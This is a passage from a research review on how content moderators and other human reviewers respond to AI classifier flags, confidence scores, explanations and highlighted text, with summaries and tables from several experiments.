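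Crowdworkers may be easier to influence than people who judge content for a living. Two experiments tested professionals. One examined the effect of seeing a claim twice and the other how schoolteachers reacted to a suggested mark, so neither tested classifier flags.

In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) studied the tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it before. They worked with TaskUs, a company that moderates content for large technology firms. In the first experiment, 199 TaskUs moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about Covid-19, half of them false. After some unrelated questions, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones.

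The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The increase was about the same for true and false headlines. Repetition raised ratings by 0.10 points on a six-point scale, much less than the 0.66-point difference between true and false headlines. Lin and colleagues separately tested members of the public in India and the Philippines, where repetition raised ratings of false headlines by 0.11 and 0.12 points. Moderators' professional experience therefore gave them no obvious protection against the effect, though the studies were not designed to compare the two populations.

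Thinking about accuracy from the start did help. In a second experiment, with 239 other moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them, and for this group repetition did not make false headlines more believable. A general warning is apparently not enough. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found about the same effect whether or not participants had learned that some statements might be false, but cues about whether particular statements were true did change the effect.

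We can't infer the size of a flag's effect from the small effect of repetition, because a flag, unlike repetition, is evidence and often comes with some authority. But the experiment counts against the idea that people who evaluate content all day become immune to irrelevant influences.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a suggested mark that was always wrong. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right, so the correct mark was easy to work out. The correct mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI. The teachers then gave their own mark.

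| Average distance from the proper mark | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggested mark too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, while the unadjusted averages in their table differ by about 14%. They found no significant difference for lenient marks, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis confirmed that the effect of the AI label differed between harsh and lenient marks.

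The label matters less than the suggested mark. In the harsh case, the suggested mark was 5 and the proper mark was 8. The average teacher was still about 1.5 points away from the proper mark, so roughly half of the error remained even though the list of right and wrong answers was on the screen. There was no group that saw no suggested mark, so we can't tell how much of this was anchoring. Teachers may have their own reasons to depart from the list, and several commented that they take illness or learning difficulties into account. But such sympathy should raise marks, so it poorly explains why so many stayed below 8.

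The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers with a postgraduate degree, those who were confident with technology and those under 51. The researchers detected no effect in the opposite groups. The differences between groups are uncertain, so this is weak evidence that education or technical confidence makes people more deferential, but it gives no reason to think that either protects against deference.

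General scepticism about AI did little to stop teachers deferring to it either. On average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students and doubted that it was ethical, yet they let its harsh marks stand more often than a colleague's. Teachers who rated the grader as more competent tended to correct harsh marks less, but they gave these ratings after choosing their own mark and may have been justifying that choice.

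If moderators behaved like these teachers, they would accept a wrong flag more readily from an AI than from a colleague, but would treat a missed violation the same way from either. Applying the grading result to moderation is a large extrapolation, because strictness may look like a sign of competence in grading, while many moderators have learned from experience that their software is too strict.

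### Why the results differ

In Schroeder and colleagues' study, showing workers suggestions more than doubled the share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of them chose. Beck and colleagues' participants, however, caught most of the planted errors, and Google's video reviewers accepted only 35% of suggested segments. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies differed in how often the suggestions were right and how agreement was counted. Still, differences between the tasks probably explain some of the contrast.

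Reviewers are probably less swayed by a suggestion when they can check it against something on the screen. The best evidence comes from the emissions study, in which the same people caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of figures that broke a rule. Catching the first kind of error only required comparing two numbers, while catching the second required understanding a definition. Similarly, a moderator can see that a "nudity" label is wrong on a photograph of a fully dressed person, but has to understand the definition of a threat to reject a "threat" label on the joke about the television ending. The comparison is not conclusive, because the study used only ten tables and some were harder than others for unrelated reasons. The Greek teachers also show that visible evidence isn't always enough.

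The subjectivity of the task is hard to separate from this. When reasonable people can disagree about the answer, a suggestion only has to be plausible for reviewers to accept it, and nothing on the screen proves it wrong. Participants in the Dianping experiment said the suggestions helped them decide when they were unsure. The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was also clear among humanities teachers but not among science teachers, though again the difference between the groups is uncertain. None of these experiments varied only the subjectivity of the task.

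Beck and colleagues tested the effort of editing a label more directly and found that it affected accuracy only slightly. But typing a number into a box ten times is little work. Google's reviewers have to choose among hundreds of policies, and every extra step slows a reviewer with a quota throughout a shift. Participants also had to click to accept a figure, so the experiment did not test labels that stand unless the reviewer changes them, which are probably more dangerous.

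The evidence on speed is similarly mixed. Schroeder and colleagues found no time savings, while Sekwenz and colleagues report faster decisions when the correct provision was highlighted. In Google's trial, the graphs saved time on long rule-breaking videos, but the suggested segments did not. A suggestion saves time if it shows the reviewer where to look or if the reviewer stops checking the content, but otherwise it adds to what they have to read.

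The evidence is also mixed on whether it matters that a suggestion comes from a machine. In the emissions study, participants with more favourable attitudes to AI undercorrected more, and the AI label affected how teachers treated harsh marks. But telling workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study that the tags came from AI made little difference, and teachers left much of the error in place even when the mark came from a colleague. Trust in AI can add to a suggestion's influence, but suggestions seem to have considerable influence without it. Merely removing the word "AI" from reviewers' screens would probably not make their judgments much more independent.

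## Does showing the classifier's confidence help?

A confidence score could show reviewers whether the classifier was almost certain or close to guessing, which a suggested verdict alone does not. At 0.97, a reviewer has good reason to accept the flag unless something in the post plainly contradicts it. A score of 0.55 carries little information, so the reviewer should rely mostly on the post itself. A reviewer who used scores this way would accept fewer wrong flags and reject fewer correct ones.

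### Why scores need calibration

Scores can guide reviewers like this only if they match frequencies, so that posts scored 0.8 are violations 80% of the time. The earlier formula for the ideal criterion shows what happens otherwise, with p now standing for the score of a single post. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12, the criterion should be 0 at a score of 0.50, −0.60 at 0.78 and −1.39 at 0.95. (This assumes that the reviewer and the classifier don't tend to misjudge the same posts.)

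Suppose a classifier is overconfident, and only 75% of the posts it scores at 0.95 break a rule. Of 1,000 such posts, 250 break no rule. A reviewer who believes the score would wrongly remove about 157 of those 250, while one who knows the true frequency would remove about 73. The second reviewer would miss more violations, 43 instead of 5, but would make fewer errors overall.

Reviewers may not notice when a classifier's confidence is miscalibrated. In an experiment on a task other than moderation, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that participants struggled to recognise miscalibration and trusted a miscalibrated AI about as much as a calibrated one. They relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one.

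Calibrated scores must also rank posts well to be useful. If 60% of the posts in a queue are violations, a classifier that gives every post a score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the reviewer distinguish violations from acceptable posts.

### Overconfident moderation models

Researchers have paid little attention to whether moderation scores meet these conditions. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) cites a survey which found that most work on toxicity had overlooked the model's confidence. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured confidence for six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public datasets. Each model either flagged an item or left it alone, and Hu used the probability the model gave to that choice as its confidence.

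Hu measured calibration by sorting each model's decisions into ten bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its share of correct decisions. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin. All six models were overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest error, 0.368. It classified only 54% of the items correctly, so if it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 90%.

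Hu then ranked each model's decisions by confidence and calculated what would happen if a platform sent the less confident half to reviewers:

| Model | Calibration error | Wrong decisions, all items | Wrong in the more confident half | Wrong in the half sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 20.5% | 8.4% | 32.6% |
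| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 46.4% | 33.2% | 59.6% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it because the halves are equal in size. Review would help much more with some models than with others. Even if reviewers made no mistakes, about 17% of all decisions would still be wrong with Llama, compared with 2% with the larger Qwen model. OLMo's calibration error is almost as low as the larger Qwen model's, but its confidence scores separate right decisions from wrong ones poorly, so a quarter of its more confident decisions are wrong.

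Hu tested no reviewers, so the table can't show how many errors people would catch. It does show that a reviewer who copied Llama's answers on the half of the posts where Llama was less confident would be wrong more often than someone tossing a coin.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the model's answer by a constant, T, chosen to fit a sample of labelled posts:

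corrected log-odds = original log-odds / T

For Mistral, the best T was 5.7, which turns a probability of 99% into 69%. Across the six models, this adjustment reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It doesn't change the verdicts or the ranking, so the displayed probabilities become better calibrated, but the model gets no better at finding violations.

A correction fitted to one mix of posts can fail on another. Half of the items in Safety-Flag were harmful. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation in that mix. If a platform then applies the same model to all uploads, and perhaps 2% of them break a rule, a post scored 0.9 has only about a 16% chance of being a violation. The platform would need to recalibrate the scores for each queue.

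The models in the table are small and well behind the best available in late 2026, so their error rates may not apply to the systems platforms now use. Newer models can be harder to check. Hu could not calculate the same calibration error for GPT-5.4 mini because OpenAI's interface hides the probabilities. A platform can instead ask such a model to rate its own confidence. In the six models, these self-ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities but worse at ranking errors.

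Hu also tested four models built for moderation. They were better calibrated on average and raised fewer false alarms, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 35% and 50% of harmful items.

The same confidence value can also correspond to different accuracy on different moderation tasks. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a separate confidence value. When its confidence was at least 0.8, Jev was right 94.3% of the time about whether Bluesky posts were safe, but only 67.6% of the time about which community rule a Reddit comment broke, if any. Choosing among many rules is harder than choosing between two answers, but Jev's confidence should have fallen to reflect that. A reviewer who learned to trust a confidence of 0.8 on the Bluesky posts would trust it far too much on the Reddit comments.

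### What a person adds at each score

Even a calibrated score helps only if people use it well. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how well people use calibrated scores when checking facts in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, last revised August 2026). They define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated machine assessment x. In their experiment, x is the probability that a statement is true, and in moderation it would be the probability that a post breaks a rule.

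Without a person, the machine would answer "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below. It would be right with probability x in the first case and 1 − x in the second, so its accuracy is whichever of the two is larger. A person adds accuracy only where

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

In an invented case, x is 0.9 and V(0.9) is 0.87. Of 1,000 posts with this score, the machine alone would get 100 wrong. Reviewers might correct half of those errors but also overturn 80 correct flags, which would leave 130 errors and lower accuracy from 0.9 to 0.87. Reviewers who combined the score with their own judgment perfectly could never do worse than the machine, since they could always copy it.

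Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 American adults online in July 2024 to measure V(x). Each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. GPT-4o scored the statements without internet access, and the researchers recalibrated its scores against the known answers. Participants saw the score and a link to a Google search, then moved a slider to give their own probability. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities also improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

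On average, participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the machine. But the average combines gains at uncertain scores with losses at confident ones:

| Score shown | Accuracy of the machine alone | Accuracy of people who see the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the classifier when its score was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse when the score was lower or higher. Google DeepMind's study of AI-written sentences found a similar pattern.

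### Too little deference, and less effort

When the machine's scores were confident, participants did worse than the machine because they overruled it too often, which is the opposite of automation bias. They seem to have trusted themselves too much. 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false.

Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical model to separate this overconfidence from distrust of the machine. In the model, correcting participants' overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave to the machine would raise it by only 0.1. The result depends on the model's assumptions, including that everyone combines their own judgment with the machine's in the same way. An earlier study that Agarwal also worked on found the reverse in radiologists, who gave the AI too little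 weight but were not overconfident. Evidence of the classifier's accuracy might help moderators if they resemble the radiologists, but they would benefit more from seeing their own error rates if they resemble the online participants.

Participants also put in less effort when scores were confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the score was 1 than when it was 0.5. This is partly sensible, since there is less to gain from checking a nearly certain answer. The researchers estimate that the lost effort did little harm overall. It mattered mainly for statements that the machine rated below 0.25, where participants' own information became less reliable.

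### The best design

In September 2024, a second experiment with 2,000 new participants compared five designs:

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything and see no scores | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see every score | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three averaged scores | 72.5% |
| The machine decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without scores | 74.7% |
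| The machine decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with scores | 74.9% |

Showing scores raised accuracy by 3.5 points when people made every decision. The best design used the classifier's decision whenever its score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and had people decide the remaining statements, a little under half of the total, with the scores shown. This was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every statement with the scores shown.

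Hiding the scores on those remaining statements lowered performance by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Scores in the middle carry little information, so people lose little by not seeing them. In this experiment, scores were most useful for deciding which cases people should judge. A platform can use them that way without displaying them, as *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) did with simulated moderators.

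Reviewers may not need fine distinctions in confidence. Participants who saw only three averaged scores (0.24, 0.57 and 0.81) did as well as those who saw exact scores. The researchers compare this design to a traffic light, but they displayed numbers, so the result doesn't show that coloured flags would work equally well.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating a platform's scores to offset reviewers' reluctance to follow them would appear to raise accuracy to 74.7% if people kept responding to the numbers as before. Once people learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the accuracy with unexaggerated scores.

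People can add less when the model is better. The researchers combined their measured V(x) with scores from GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, a leading model in mid-2026. On its own, the model was right 86.4% of the time. The best division of labour would raise this to 86.7%, with people deciding about 14% of statements. Having people decide every statement with the scores in view would lower it to 83.0%. The 86.7% and 83.0% figures are predictions based on how people behaved when working with GPT-4o. The newer model is also more accurate than these results suggest, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous reference labels.

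### Few tests with moderators

Almost no published experiment has shown calibrated scores to people doing moderation work. Google's video trial comes closest, but its score graphs also showed reviewers where to look, which may explain most of their benefit. The trial did not compare the graphs with plain marks at the same points in the video.

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) asked 232 people recruited online to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the judgment of one group of annotators. Adding a stronger model's prediction did not improve accuracy, which was 48.2% with the prediction and 49.8% without it. The prediction was a label without a confidence score, so participants could not tell when to give it more weight than their own view.

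In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2022) had people write rules describing where a moderation model could be trusted, instead of judging each post with its help. The results were promising, but they concern how well people can judge a model in general, not how they respond to a score on a particular post.

People may treat an AI's confident accusations, such as flags, differently from its confident judgments that nothing is wrong. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compared participants' ratings with those of an AI. Participants' ratings differed from a low-accuracy AI's by an average of 39.5 points when it was very confident that a statement was deceptive, and by 22.6 points when it was very confident that a statement was truthful. With a high-accuracy AI, the average differences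 were 26.4 and 15.1 points.

Even people who ignored the AI would usually give more moderate answers than its extreme ratings, so some distance from those ratings is inevitable. That doesn't explain why participants moved further from accusations. If moderators reacted the same way, a high score might lead them to clear a post they should remove. But the Greek teachers let an AI's harsh marks stand more often than a colleague's, so not everyone is reluctant to accept an AI's accusations.

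### From facts to rules

Moderation often lacks the clear answers that fact-checking has. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) analysed 501,540 judgments about whether comments should stay up. In 57% the answer was to allow the comment, in 15% to remove it, and in 27% that it depended on context. For a comment in the last group, a confidence score of 0.6 might mean that the classifier lacks information or that people disagree about the rule. More careful reading can resolve the first kind of uncertainty but may not the second.

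In practice, a moderation score can only be calibrated against reviewers' decisions. If those reviewers had seen the classifier's flags, the comparison between V(x) and the machine would favour automation, because a reviewer who correctly overruled a flag would sometimes be counted as wrong.

The participants' advantage in the middle of the range may also be hard to reproduce. They took about 47 seconds per statement and said they had used outside sources for 64% of them, while GPT-4o could not search the web. A TikTok reviewer with 21 seconds for a video has little time to look anything up. But a reviewer who can see the thread around a comment may have information that the classifier lacks. In the example about a television ending, the trailer above the comment could show the reviewer that the comment is a joke.

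Participants also had unusually good conditions for learning when to trust the machine. The researchers told them that the scores were calibrated, showed them the right answer after every statement, and paid them for accuracy. Moderators seldom learn whether a particular decision was right, and their working conditions can encourage them to agree with the classifier. They might therefore follow confident scores too readily instead of too rarely, so the experiment is weak evidence that deference is uncommon in moderation.

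V(x) also weights both kinds of error equally. In the invented case at 0.9, the machine alone makes 100 errors, all wrong removals, while review results in 50 wrong removals and 80 missed violations. Review produces more errors in total, but a platform that considers a wrong removal more than 1.6 times as bad as a missed violation should still prefer it. For threats of violence, the platform might instead consider a missed violation worse than a wrong removal.

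The cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 are therefore a poor guide to where a platform should stop using reviewers. The method is easier to apply to other platforms. A platform that already shows scores could measure its own V(x) by asking people to label a sample of reviewed posts without seeing the scores or earlier decisions. It would need about 1,100 posts near a score of 0.9 to estimate V(0.9) to within 2 percentage points, and a separate sample for each rule and language.

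## Do explanations and highlighted text help reviewers catch errors?

An explanation gives the reviewer a reason along with the flag. For the joke about the television ending, the reason might be "The author states an intent to kill the reader." A reviewer may notice that this leaves out the words "if you spoil the ending," recognize the classifier's mistake, and clear the comment. But a fluent reason can make a wrong flag more convincing and lead the reviewer to remove a joke they would have left up after seeing the flag alone.

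Average accuracy can rise just because people agree more often with advice that is mostly right, as seems to have happened in the used-car experiment, so it can't show whether they are better at spotting wrong advice. Explanations help reviewers catch errors only if reviewers reject more wrong flags without also rejecting more correct ones.

### A test with Snapchat's moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations on 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, none of them new hires. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts in English, of which 800 came with no explanation. Another 800 came with a generic explanation, the text of the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. The other 800 came with a structured explanation, which highlighted parts of the post and linked them to the policy. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it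 would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who were clearly faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no clear change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who were clearly slower | 7 | 3 |
| Said they used it consistently | 2 | 15 |
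| Said they used it only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Said they ignored it | 3 | 2 |
| Preferred it | 2 | 21 |

Structured explanations saved moderators 7.4% of their time. At about 18 seconds per post, that is 22 minutes on a queue of 1,000 posts. The three moderators who became slower had all started with the structured explanations. They may still have been getting used to the task, since nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from those they usually review.

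Highlights could save time by helping moderators find the relevant words or by leading them to skip the rest of the post, so faster decisions are not necessarily better. The accuracy results are more informative because Calabrese and colleagues planted errors. One post in ten broke no rule but came with an explanation of why it supposedly did. For example, the original annotation of "Women like me are scum? Shut up" marks "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult. The researchers deleted that mark, so the remaining highlights made the post look like an attack on women.

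The researchers found no significant change in accuracy with either kind of explanation, even on the innocent posts. They seem to have pooled all the moderators' decisions, which would give about 2,000 judgments of innocent posts in each setting, enough to detect a change of roughly 4 percentage points. Wrong explanations therefore don't seem to have misled these moderators much, but explanations didn't help them catch more errors either.

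The experiment can't show how much the moderators deferred to the flag. In every setting, they saw a notice that someone had reported the post as potentially harmful, and 90% of the posts were violations, so a moderator who removed everything would have scored 90%. Without explanations, individual moderators scored between 73% and 92%. Some of their apparent mistakes may have been disagreements with the reference labels, which came from crowdworkers. Platforms normally treat professional moderators' decisions as the standard.

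Another tenth of the posts were real violations with wrong explanations, for instance ones that named the wrong target. Accuracy didn't change there either, but this is weak evidence about whether the explanations persuaded moderators, because a moderator who believed the wrong reason would still have correctly removed the post.

The explanations were also better than software could produce at the time. The researchers adapted them from human annotations because the best published model for structured explanations had an F1 of only 0.53. Although 80% of the explanations were correct, moderators who noticed the errors complained about them. They also stressed that they still had to read the whole post for context.

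### When the explanation is wrong

Crowdworkers may be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which wrong explanations seemed to persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post contained hate speech. They add that lay people often change such judgments over time even without new information, so the explanations may not have caused all the changes.

*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested free-text explanations on 454 American crowdworkers, who each judged the same 30 posts. Ten posts were easy to judge, ten were toxic in a way that a reader could miss, such as a remark implying that women are too weak to carry something, and ten were harmless but looked offensive, usually because they contained swearing. Some workers saw explanations from the language model GPT-3.5, which named the group a post targeted and the stereotype it implied,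 or gave a reason why the post was harmless. Others saw similar explanations written by two of the researchers, and others saw only the name of the targeted group.

Workers chose among four responses, from allowing a post to blocking it for everyone. The table shows how often they chose the right one:

| Explanation | Easy posts | Subtly toxic posts | Harmless posts that look toxic | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
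| None | 85.4% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 61.8% |
| Targeted group only | 81.5% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 61.7% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| Written by experts | 84.4% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 66.5% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model's explanations raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 2.4 points. But accuracy on the harmless posts fell by 2.1 points, so they did not improve accuracy overall. The expert explanations helped with both kinds of hard post and made little difference on easy ones, where workers had less to learn.

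The expert explanations were always right, so workers could have improved just by believing them. The gain therefore doesn't show that workers learned to reason about stereotypes, or that they would have noticed a mistake. Even with expert explanations, workers were right about only 64.1% of the subtly toxic posts when the researchers reduced the four responses to "toxic" and "not toxic", so they went against a correct explanation more than a third of the time.

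GPT-3.5's explanations were wrong for five of the 30 posts, four of them subtly toxic. One was the joke "Alabama where eharmony and ancestry are the same website", which implies that people there marry their relatives. The model described it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Of the workers who saw this explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. The model correctly identified the stereotype in a post attacking a transgender person, and its explanation raised the share of correct judgments from 39.7% to 60.2%.

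In these two cases, the explanation moved workers towards the model's view by similar amounts, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers chose the cases as illustrations, so they don't establish the average effect of a wrong explanation. But they do show that a worker could accept an explanation that missed the point of a joke, even with the joke on the screen.

Workers' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their quality. About 77% of those who saw the model's explanations said they became more aware of subtle stereotypes as a result, compared with 78% of those who saw the experts' explanations. A platform that asks its moderators whether explanations are useful might therefore get the same answer for a good tool and a misleading one.

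Four of the five wrong explanations presented a toxic post as harmless. In a queue of flagged posts, a wrong explanation instead gives a reason to remove a harmless post. *BIASX* included only one error of that kind, so it is weak evidence on whether explanations lead reviewers to uphold wrong flags. GPT-3.5 is also very old by late 2026. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but its wrong explanations might be more convincing.

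Unlike Snapchat's moderators, the crowdworkers took longer when they saw any kind of explanation, with a median of about 15 seconds per post compared with 10.6 seconds without one. Even the name of the targeted group, only one or two words long, added about 4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of more deliberate thought, but workers who saw only the group's name were no more accurate overall than those who saw no explanation.

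*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives another reason not to treat slow decisions as a sign of careful checking. Participants followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model explained them, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. Participants who saw the most persuasive explanations took much longer to decide, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

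### Highlighting and softening the text

Many tools highlight words instead of explaining a verdict in sentences. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested explanations that show which parts of a post most affected an unreliable toxicity classifier's verdict. They found that these explanations did not help people notice when the classifier was wrong.

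One likely reason is that such highlights show which words raised the score but not whether the score is right. A classifier might highlight "I will kill you" both in a real threat and in the joke about the television ending. Snapchat's structured explanations also gave the role each phrase played in the violation, so a moderator could compare a claim such as "this phrase names the target" with the post itself.

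Another approach changes the words before the reviewer reads them. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to protect moderators from the emotional effects of hate speech. It covers the name of the targeted group and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones, so a country's "downfall" becomes its "embarrassing moment". The researchers tested it on 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had moderated an online community. Each person judged 100 Korean-language news comments, half of them hateful, in one of four versions.

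The share of harmless comments that each group deleted follows from its accuracy and recall, because half of the comments were harmless:

| Version of the comments | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted (recall) | Harmless comments deleted (calculated) | Average time for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words, with highlights | 79% | 62% | about 4% | 18 minutes |
| Target hidden | 75% | 54% | about 4% | 18 minutes |
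| Offensive words softened | 80% | 67% | about 7% | 26 minutes |
| Both changes, with the original words available on request | 79% | 71% | about 13% | 25 minutes |

Park and colleagues report that the system preserved accuracy and slightly increased recall, but neither differed significantly between the groups. With only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a drop in accuracy of as much as 7 percentage points with the full system. People using the full system also seem to have deleted about three times as many harmless comments as those who saw the original words, which makes the higher recall less encouraging. If the differences are real, the system made people more willing to delete comments, but no better at telling hateful ones from harmless ones.

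This is surprising because people who saw the altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe. Interviews suggest an explanation. Participants who saw the original offensive words often based their decisions on those words, and one said they had "focused on the underlined words". Those who saw softened versions more often considered what the whole comment meant, so they may have deleted comments that made a hateful argument in mild words, while other participants let such comments pass.

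The experiment can't show whether highlighting itself helps, because the comparison group saw highlights too. Park and colleagues also marked words in the harmless comments, so that participants couldn't treat a highlight as a sign of hate speech. On a real platform, a highlight usually means the software has found something suspicious.

Participants also had no machine errors to catch, because people had checked the labels and chosen the softened wording by hand. A language model softening messages unsupervised might turn "I will kill you" into "I will be very angry with you". That would help a reviewer clear the joke about the ending, but it would also disguise a real threat. Letting reviewers see the original reduces this risk only if they choose to look at it.

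The system didn't achieve its main purpose on the researchers' measures either. Participants in every group felt worse and more tired after the task, with no significant difference between groups, although many said in interviews that the softened wording had protected them.

### The average effect of explanations

Research on other tasks also gives little reason to expect explanations to improve decisions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 comparisons between people who saw only an AI's prediction and people who also saw an explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. The results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.59 to a gain of 0.74.

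A newer analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers three times as many articles. It found a statistically significant but very small average gain of 0.09 standard deviations among about 7,700 participants. In the used-car experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, that gain would be about 1 percentage point.

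Even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but in those with a low risk it was only 0.05 and no longer significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People given both a prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, so nearly all the benefit seems to come from the prediction.

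An average effect near zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations make them accept more right advice and more wrong advice, so the gains and losses cancel out. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted others' incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Adding analyses from a language model did not significantly change their accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, whether the analyses appeared together or one at a time.

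The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, which varied explanations separately from the other information on the screen, had a different result. Participants followed 74.6% of correct advice with an explanation and 69.9% without one. They rejected 37.7% of wrong advice with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations improved accuracy because participants followed correct advice more often, but participants showed no sign of catching more of the AI's errors.

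Explanations may work better when they contain something people can check. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Their own explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave participants no new evidence about the car. In moderation, an explanation that quotes the message a comment replies to might be more useful than one that fluently restates the flag, because reviewers could read the message and interpret it themselves.

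### When several classifiers agree

A screen can also show the verdicts of several classifiers at once, which looks to the reviewer like independent confirmation. The separate verdicts on a car's photographs and its specifications in Mishra and colleagues' study could give the same impression. The two verdicts agreed for half of the cars. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed, so agreement didn't make it more likely to be right.

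| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts agree but are hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Separate verdicts agree and are visible | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Separate verdicts disagree but are hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Separate verdicts disagree and are visible | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Visible agreement made participants follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, while visible disagreement had practically no effect. The researchers had expected participants to treat disagreement as a warning and examine those cars more closely.

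Accuracy still rose by 3.8 points when participants could see the agreement, because most of the advice was right. In content moderation, the benefit would depend on the classifiers' precision. If moderators responded as strongly as these participants, seeing agreement on 1,000 flags with 75% precision would lead them to confirm 69 more violations and remove 31 more innocent posts. At 60% precision, they would confirm 55 more violations but remove 50 more innocent posts. Below about 58%, showing the agreement would cause more errors than it prevented. These figures are only illustrative, since the participants were lay people judging car prices and the wrong advice in each category covered only eight cars.

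Agreement between classifiers can be evidence that a post breaks a rule, but its strength depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose half of the posts in a queue break a rule, and each of two classifiers flags 80% of the violations and 30% of the innocent posts. A post that the first classifier flags has a 73% chance of being a violation. If the classifiers' errors are independent, a post that both flag has an 88% chance. If the second classifier always gives the same answer as the first, the chance stays at 73%, although the reviewer sees two flags.

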